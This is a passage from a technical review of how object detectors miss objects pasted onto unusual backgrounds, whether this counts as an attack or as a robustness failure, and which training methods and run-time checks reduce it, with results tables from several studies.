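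It is hard to see why an attacker would use transplanting to hide an object from a detector. An editor who doesn't want the detector to report a pasted elephant can leave it out of the photograph, and one who wants to hide a chair already there can paint over it. Gilmer and colleagues make the same argument about stop signs. Many papers imagine an attacker who makes a barely visible change to a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

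They suggest sorting attackers by what their input has to achieve. Transplanting makes sense for some of them.

| What the attacker's input must do | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Use for transplanting |
|---|---|---|
| Look identical to a given image | They found no convincing example | None, because the change is obvious |
| Keep the content of a given image | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally | Showing a particular object on a new background |
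| Look like a normal input | Wearing a disguise in front of guards | Placing a real object in an odd setting |
| Contain a certain kind of content | Sending spam, or posting banned images | Showing any object of a banned class |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone | None, because simpler edits work |

Transplanting matters where people have to see the object. Suppose a marketplace bans a type of product and uses a detector to screen listing photographs. A seller can't delete the product from the photograph, because buyers need to see it, but can move it onto a different background. The photograph doesn't have to look untouched, and many product pictures have artificial backgrounds anyway.

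Even here, transplanting helps an attacker only if it works better than the simplest strategy, which is to submit ordinary images and wait for the model to make a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Suppose the detector misses 10% of such products in ordinary photographs. The seller then needs ten photographs on average to get one past the filter. Suppose an arbitrary new background raises the miss rate to 23%, roughly the rise for Faster R-CNN in Zlotnikov and colleagues' test with backgrounds sorted by spelling. The seller now needs between four and five. This is a modest improvement, and a site that bans sellers after their first rejected photograph would stop most of them either way.

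A seller with a copy of the detector could instead try hundreds of backgrounds at home and upload only a picture that worked. This attack is much stronger, but it requires the seller to have the right detector or one that fails on the same pictures.

The other plausible case is an attacker who can't edit the camera's image but might leave a real obstacle in an odd place on a road, where a detector is unlikely to recognise it. The evidence that oddness alone would hide the obstacle is weak, since Grounding DINO missed strange generated objects on real streets only slightly more often than real ones. An attacker would probably gain more by choosing a dark corner or a camouflaged spot, which would also fool a human driver.

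A moving camera also makes transplanting harder to use as an attack, because a small shift in position can bring the detection back in the next frame. Ian Goodfellow argues in a paper with Gilmer and colleagues that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Misses of transplanted objects are fairly easy to find, but there is little evidence that they are repeatable or shared.

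### The case for a robustness test

Transplanting can also be read as a robustness test with no adversary. Rosenfeld and colleagues never describe an attacker. They introduce the problem as one of reliability in areas such as driving and medical imaging, and call their images "of a somewhat opposite flavor" to adversarial examples. An adversarial example changes the model's answer through an alteration people can't see, while a transplant adds an obvious object that the detector sometimes misses.

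Gilmer and colleagues also read the 2018 paper this way, citing it in their discussion of self-driving cars as a sign of how brittle detectors are. They recommend work on robustness to "naturally-occuring transformations" of this sort. Their other examples include stop signs that blow over in the wind and pedestrians with road signs printed on their shirts. A car has to stop for a sofa on the motorway whether the sofa fell off a lorry or somebody put it there.

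The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also leaves out flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy". By that rule, it covers a picture with a pasted-in elephant if someone uploads it to get past a filter, but not if a researcher pasted the elephant in at random to see what happens.

A robustness test should compare the detector's average miss rate over backgrounds it is likely to encounter with its miss rate for the same objects in their original photographs. A security test should measure how often an attacker succeeds, given a stated number of attempts and a stated amount of access. These measurements can differ widely, as the gap between Xiao and colleagues' average and worst-case results for classifiers shows.

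Most of the evidence on transplanting is better read as evidence about robustness than about attacks. Even Tian and colleagues, who called their method an attack, tested it on a classifier rather than a detector. "Attack" is a fair name for what someone could do to a content filter, but as a general description of the experiments it overstates what they measured.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a large advantage when the attacker has to commit first. Pasting random objects into random photographs is a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on the model, so the defender can generate any number of images the same way and train on them. A search guided by the detector's output is harder to prepare for, because retraining the detector also changes which images the search will find.

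## Training and checks that reduce the failure

Developers can try to reduce misses by training a detector on pictures with pasted objects, or by checking its output while it runs. The evidence for training is better, but nearly all the gains were measured on ordinary photographs or generated scenes, not on real photographs with transplanted objects.

### What pasted objects teach a detector

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures, 200 of them kitchens, and toasters appear in 100 of the kitchens and nowhere else. A kitchen is then a strong clue that a toaster is present. If a developer pastes toasters into half of the pictures without one, toasters appear in 75% of the kitchens and 50% of the other pictures, so a kitchen becomes a weak clue. Outside kitchens, only the toaster's own pixels distinguish the pictures that have one from those that don't.

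Pasting objects onto new backgrounds to make training images saves labeling work because the program that places each object can also output its correct box. *Cut, Paste and Learn* used this method with kitchen products in 2017. According to *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023), the procedure pastes each object at many sizes and shapes onto varied backgrounds and works with any type of detector. *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* reports gains over strong baselines on COCO and LVIS, a dataset with many rare classes. The pasting did not lengthen training or slow the finished model.

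A detector can also overfit to the artificial edges of pasted objects. *Optimizing Data Augmentation for Real-Time Small UAV Detection* (2026) describes a very small drone detector that did so even after the researchers adjusted the brightness of the pasted drones and chose their positions carefully. If the training data has only boxes and no outlines, the pasted rectangle also includes some of the object's original background.

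In *Control Copy-Paste* (2025), which used aerial and satellite images, pasting three examples of each class into 40 different contexts made a detector about as good as one trained on 20 examples. Using an image generator to separate the objects completely from their backgrounds improved performance by up to another 3.81%.

### Likely places and random places

Placing objects at random can reduce detection accuracy, as it did for the boats that Dvornik and colleagues pasted. To address this, they used a convolutional network to estimate, from the area around a box, how likely each class is to be inside it. They then pasted objects only where they were likely to appear, which improved accuracy on PASCAL VOC, especially when there were few labelled examples.

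Pasting objects into training images where they are likely to appear probably does little against transplanting. It puts more boats on water, which strengthens the detector's association between the two. That helps on PASCAL VOC, whose test photographs also mostly show boats on water, but it could leave the detector just as likely to miss a boat in a car park, or more so. Whether to paste objects in likely or random places therefore depends on whether the developer cares more about ordinary or unusual photographs.

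### Retraining on pictures that caused errors

Wang retrained an SSD MobileNet detector on pictures that had made it fail. The detector was first trained for 200,000 steps on 900 driving photographs labelled with ten classes. Wang then used MetaOD to insert objects into the same photographs and found 18,707 composites that caused errors. Training continued in three versions, each for 10,000 more steps. The table gives the average mAP over those last steps on 100 unedited test photographs.

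| Pictures used for the last 10,000 steps | mAP |
|---|---|
| The 900 originals | 9.3 |
| The originals and 900 composites that caused errors | 10.5 |
| The originals and 900 composites not chosen for causing errors | 8.6 |

Choosing the composites by their errors seems to have mattered, since the unselected ones lowered the score. But a difference of about one point on 100 photographs could easily be chance. The detector was also unusual in that it had probably memorised its 900 training photographs, since 200,000 steps at 48 pictures per step go through them more than 10,000 times.

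The labels are a bigger problem for detecting transplanted objects. Wang reused each host photograph's labels, so the inserted objects had no boxes. Training penalises a detector for reporting an unlabelled object, so these composites taught it to ignore inserted cars. That may make its output for the original objects more stable, which is what MetaOD tests, but it could also make the detector miss inserted objects more often.

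### Retraining on changed backgrounds

Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training photographs plus about 11,000 edited ones, in which the edited objects kept their labels. They did this eight times, with a different type of edit each time. The table shows each model's AP at an IoU of 0.5 on 990 unedited photographs, and the share of that AP it kept when the researchers put objects on new backgrounds.

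| Added pictures | AP, unedited photographs | Share of AP kept on new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 34.6% |
| Objects on new backgrounds | 89.9 | 38.5% |
| Shrunken objects | 90.3 | 35.6% |
| Enlarged objects | 88.8 | 35.6% |
| Rotated objects | 89.9 | 34.8% |
| Moved objects | 90.0 | 35.2% |
| Plain-colour backgrounds | 89.5 | 35.5% |
| Gradient backgrounds | 90.0 | 35.8% |
| Noise backgrounds | 90.4 | 35.5% |

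Zlotnikov and colleagues highlight the five versions with new backgrounds or with objects they shrank, enlarged, rotated or moved. On unedited photographs, AP rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points with these versions, and misses fell by 8.9% to 21.1%. The two results are not separate evidence, because the misses the paper lists are 1 minus AP.

In the test on new backgrounds, the most relevant one here, training on new backgrounds raised the share of AP kept by only 3.9 points, from 34.6%. Training on the other edits raised it by 1.2 points or less. The standard YOLO26M kept 93% of its AP in the main test, so the two tests must differ in more than the training.

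Training on new backgrounds raises the average on the four tests of other kinds of edit by 0.7 points, from 87.2% to 87.9%. The paper reports a gain of 11.3 points because its baseline average includes the test on new backgrounds, by far the hardest of the five, while the retrained model's average leaves it out.

An image generator can also supply the new backgrounds. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Background Augmentation Method for Object Detection with Diffusion Model*, kept the labelled objects and had Stable Diffusion repaint the rest with the prompt "Generate a clean background". The generator sometimes extended objects beyond their outlines, so the researchers left a narrow margin around each object unpainted. New backgrounds raised mAP by up to 5.3% when the detector trained on only a tenth of COCO. Repainting the objects instead worked less well and could lower accuracy,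 partly because the new objects didn't fill the old outlines. These gains were again measured on ordinary photographs.

Training on varied backgrounds may help less on difficult tasks. In tests on image classifiers, *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) paired every training object with a background from another class, which doubled the training set. The method worked well on simple tasks such as Waterbirds, a benchmark for telling birds apart on misleading backgrounds, but less well as the tasks became harder. The paper suggests that a model trained this way may still fail on combinations of object and background that were not in its training data, especially ones an attacker chooses.

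### Favouring objects that rarely appear together

Most copy-paste methods choose what to paste without regard to what the picture already shows. Gairola and colleagues proposed Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), which favours unusual partners. It takes the class of the largest labelled object in a training picture as the anchor *a*, and chooses each class *j* to paste with probability

*P*(*j* | *a*) ∝ π(*j*) × exp(β × *A*(*a*, *j*)), where *A*(*a*, *j*) = (1 − NPMI(*a*, *j*)) / 2

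Here π(*j*) is the same for every class, so the classes differ only in *A*. *A* is 0 for classes that always appear together in COCO's training photographs and 1 for classes that never do. The constant β sets how strongly AAS favours unusual pairs. At β = 0 every class is equally likely. Gairola and colleagues used β = 3.5. Suppose the anchor is a toaster and there are only three classes to choose from.

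| Class to paste | NPMI with toaster | *A* | exp(3.5 × *A*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 6.5% |
| Car | −0.2 | 0.6 | 8.2 | 18.5% |
| Giraffe | never together | 1 | 33.1 | 75.0% |

A uniform choice would give each class a one-third chance. AAS still pastes some microwaves, which keeps ordinary combinations in the training data. After choosing a class, it resizes a cut-out of that class to a typical size and pastes it at a random position. One picture can receive up to 19 pasted objects.

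The published detector results depend on the training procedure as well as this formula. Gairola and colleagues first trained each detector with an existing method, either Simple Copy-Paste or X-Paste, which pastes both photographed and generated objects. For the last epochs they added 7,805 generated scenes with unusual combinations and used AAS to paste more objects into those scenes. They then averaged the resulting weights with those of the original run. The table shows AP for Co-DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone.

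| Training | All COCO validation photographs | Typical photographs | Atypical photographs | Gap | Generated scenes, classes never together in COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.8 | 53.2 | 44.0 | 9.2 | 83.3 |
| Simple Copy-Paste | 52.1 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 9.0 | 87.5 |
| Simple Copy-Paste + AAS | 52.9 | 54.0 | 45.5 | 8.5 | 90.1 |
| X-Paste | 50.9 | 52.0 | 43.0 | 9.0 | 90.4 |
| X-Paste + AAS | 51.4 | 52.1 | 43.3 | 8.8 | 92.1 |
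| Mosaic | 45.8 | 46.1 | 39.7 | 6.4 | 69.3 |

On the generated scenes, AP rose from 83.3 to 92.1 with X-Paste and AAS. Plain X-Paste accounts for 7.1 of those 8.8 points, and AAS added the other 1.7. On real photographs, the gap between typical and atypical scenes barely shrank, from 9.2 points to 8.8 or 8.5. The detector that scored best on generated scenes did slightly worse on real atypical photographs (43.3) than the one with standard training (44.0). Simple Copy-Paste with AAS is better for practical use because it raised AP on atypical photographs by 1.5 points and didn't lower it anywhere else.

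A training method can narrow the gap between AP on typical and atypical photographs while lowering both. Mosaic, which stitches four training pictures into one, has the smallest gap in the table only because it lowered AP more on typical photographs than on atypical ones.

The paper's abstract gives larger reductions in the gap, 1.6 points on COCO and 23.0 on generated scenes, both for the classifier DINOv3. In the test where people and models listed what they saw, the share of main objects that DINOv3 found in the strange scenes rose from 67% to 96% after training with X-Paste and to 97% with AAS, about the same as for people. This large fall in misses was for a classifier on generated pictures, not for an object detector.

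Gairola and colleagues also tried removing context instead of varying it. They took COCO photographs containing exactly two classes, erased one class, filled the hole and trained DINOv3 on the result. The gap on generated scenes narrowed only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, while the gap on COCO widened from 4.8 to 5.2. Their explanation is that a model that often sees an object alone still hasn't seen it alongside unusual objects.

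### Why generated scenes may overstate the gain

The scores on generated scenes may overstate the real gain because the detectors could have learned the image generator's style during training. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated both the benchmark and the 7,805 extra training scenes, and a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated many of the objects that X-Paste pastes.

The 7,805 extra scenes used only 40 of COCO's 80 classes, so Gairola and colleagues tested Co-DINO on benchmark scenes made up entirely of the other 40. On the never-co-occurring scenes among these, it scored 84.1 with standard training, 89.7 with X-Paste, and 92.7 with X-Paste and AAS. The gain is evidently not limited to the classes in the extra scenes. They also redrew some scenes with the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the scores were 80.7, 88.0 and 89.2, in the same order. This second generator belongs to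 the same family as the first, so the results on the redrawn scenes are weak evidence about real photographs.

Objects365, a separate dataset of real photographs, is a harder test. When COCO's statistics defined the unusual pairs, Co-DINO's gap there was 2.4 points with standard training and 2.0 to 2.3 points with AAS. For Grounding DINO, every kind of retraining on COCO lowered AP on Objects365 by 0.9 to 2.0 points, and AAS recovered at most 0.4 points of that loss. Retraining a broad detector to handle unusual pairs could reduce its accuracy on other photographs by more than it improves accuracy on those pairs.

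### Training against small perturbations

Adversarial training, the standard defence against pixel-level perturbations, trains a model on perturbed images. It may make the model rely more on context. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed this effect for linear regression.

Adversarial training can make a model rely more on the background, as a simplified example shows. Suppose two models predict a number from an object feature, which always equals the right answer, and a background feature, which usually does. The first model puts all its weight on the object feature. The second gives each feature a weight of 0.5, so the two models usually agree. An attacker who can change the features by a Euclidean distance of up to ε can move the first model's answer by up to ε, but the second's by only about 0.71ε, because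 its weight is split between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model, which is wrong when the background feature no longer matches the right answer.

The effect depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Under an L∞ limit, which lets every feature change by ε, the attacker can shift the model's answer by ε whether it uses one feature or both, so spreading the weight brings no benefit. But if the background feature is twice as large as the object feature, a model can use it with half the weight, which halves the damage. Moayeri and colleagues likewise found that training against L1 and L2 changes increased reliance on the misleading features, while training against L∞ changes did so only when those features were larger in scale than the useful ones.

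*ObjectCompose* (2024) tested real networks by keeping the object in a photograph and changing its background. Adversarially trained ResNet classifiers lost a lot of accuracy on ordinary background changes. On backgrounds optimised to fool a model, those trained against larger perturbations did better. Adversarial training may help against such backgrounds, but the evidence gives no reason to expect it to help against transplanting. These results are for regression models and classifiers, and a detector could behave differently.

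### Checks while the detector runs

One check that needs no retraining is to cut the picture into overlapping crops, run the detector on each and combine the boxes. An object outside a crop can't affect the detections inside it, so this should prevent some of the long-distance disturbance that Rosenfeld and colleagues saw. Many detectors also resize their input, which makes objects in a crop larger. When Zlotnikov and colleagues enlarged objects in their original photographs, misses fell by 8.5% on average.

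Crops keep the background right next to the object, however, and that background may matter most. In the 2018 test with the partly visible cat, the pixels inside the cat's own box were enough to make YOLOv3 report a zebra. Crops can also cut objects in half and remove context that small objects need. Using four crops plus the full picture means running the detector five times, and each run can add false positives. Experiments are needed to find out how many transplanted objects crops would recover.

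Another kind of check looks for detections that don't fit the scene. *Connecting the Dots* describes one for Faster R-CNN, designed to catch pixel-level perturbations and patches. It works as follows:

1. Take the detector's region proposals and connect each of them to all the others and to the scene as a whole.
2. Update each region's features with information from the rest of the picture, and record how much the surroundings changed them. The features and this record together form the region's context profile.
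3. For each class, and for "background", train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the profiles of untampered regions.
4. At run time, give each region's profile to the auto-encoder for the label that the detector chose. If the reconstruction is poor, flag the region.

A stop sign that an attacker has altered so that the detector labels it a speed limit sign still has a zebra crossing and a street name nearby. Its profile doesn't look like a speed limit sign's, so the auto-encoder for speed limit signs reconstructs it badly. The auto-encoder for "background" is meant to catch hidden objects, and could in principle flag a missed elephant if the detector had proposed a region for it.

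The check scored an AUC above 0.95 in most tests on PASCAL VOC and COCO. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered region gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.95 still allows many false alarms. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of tampered regions also flags about 15% of clean ones. With 300 proposals, that would be about 44 false alarms in a clean image.

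The check was built for attacks that make the detector mislabel an object that belongs in the scene. A transplanted object doesn't belong in the scene, but the detector may still label it correctly, so the check may flag a correct detection.

### What a detector loses by ignoring context

Context is often useful, which limits every remedy here. Jamali and colleagues give the example of a car wheel that nobody could identify from its own features but is obvious once the rest of the car is visible. They add that for very small objects, even the immediate surroundings may not be enough, and the detector needs the whole scene.

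Even a detector that combined an object's appearance and its background perfectly could miss a real but very unusual object. A blurred shape might be twice as likely to look the way it does if it is a keyboard as if it is not, and a monitor behind it might make the odds of a keyboard 3 to 1. Together these give odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 86%, compared with 67% if the background gave even odds. But if an elephant's pixels are 1,000 times as likely to come from an elephant as from something else, and the odds against an elephant in a living room are 10,000 to 1, the final odds are 1 to 10. That is a probability of 9%, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports nothing. Giving context less weight would recover the elephant but lower the detector's confidence about the keyboard.

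In experiments by Gairola and colleagues, this drawback was small. Simple Copy-Paste with AAS raised Co-DINO's AP on ordinary COCO photographs by 1.1 points. On generated scenes where the main object filled at most 4% of the picture, X-Paste with AAS raised AP from 87.2 to 91.0 when the surrounding objects were typical and from 85.0 to 92.2 when they were atypical. Generated scenes show every object in full and in focus, so they provide little evidence about blurred or half-hidden objects, for which detectors need context most.

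The harm a run-time check can do depends on how the software responds to a flag. A content filter can send a flagged photograph to a human moderator, who will recognise an out-of-place elephant at once. A car that discarded every detection that didn't fit the scene would ignore a sofa on the motorway, one of the objects it most needs to detect.
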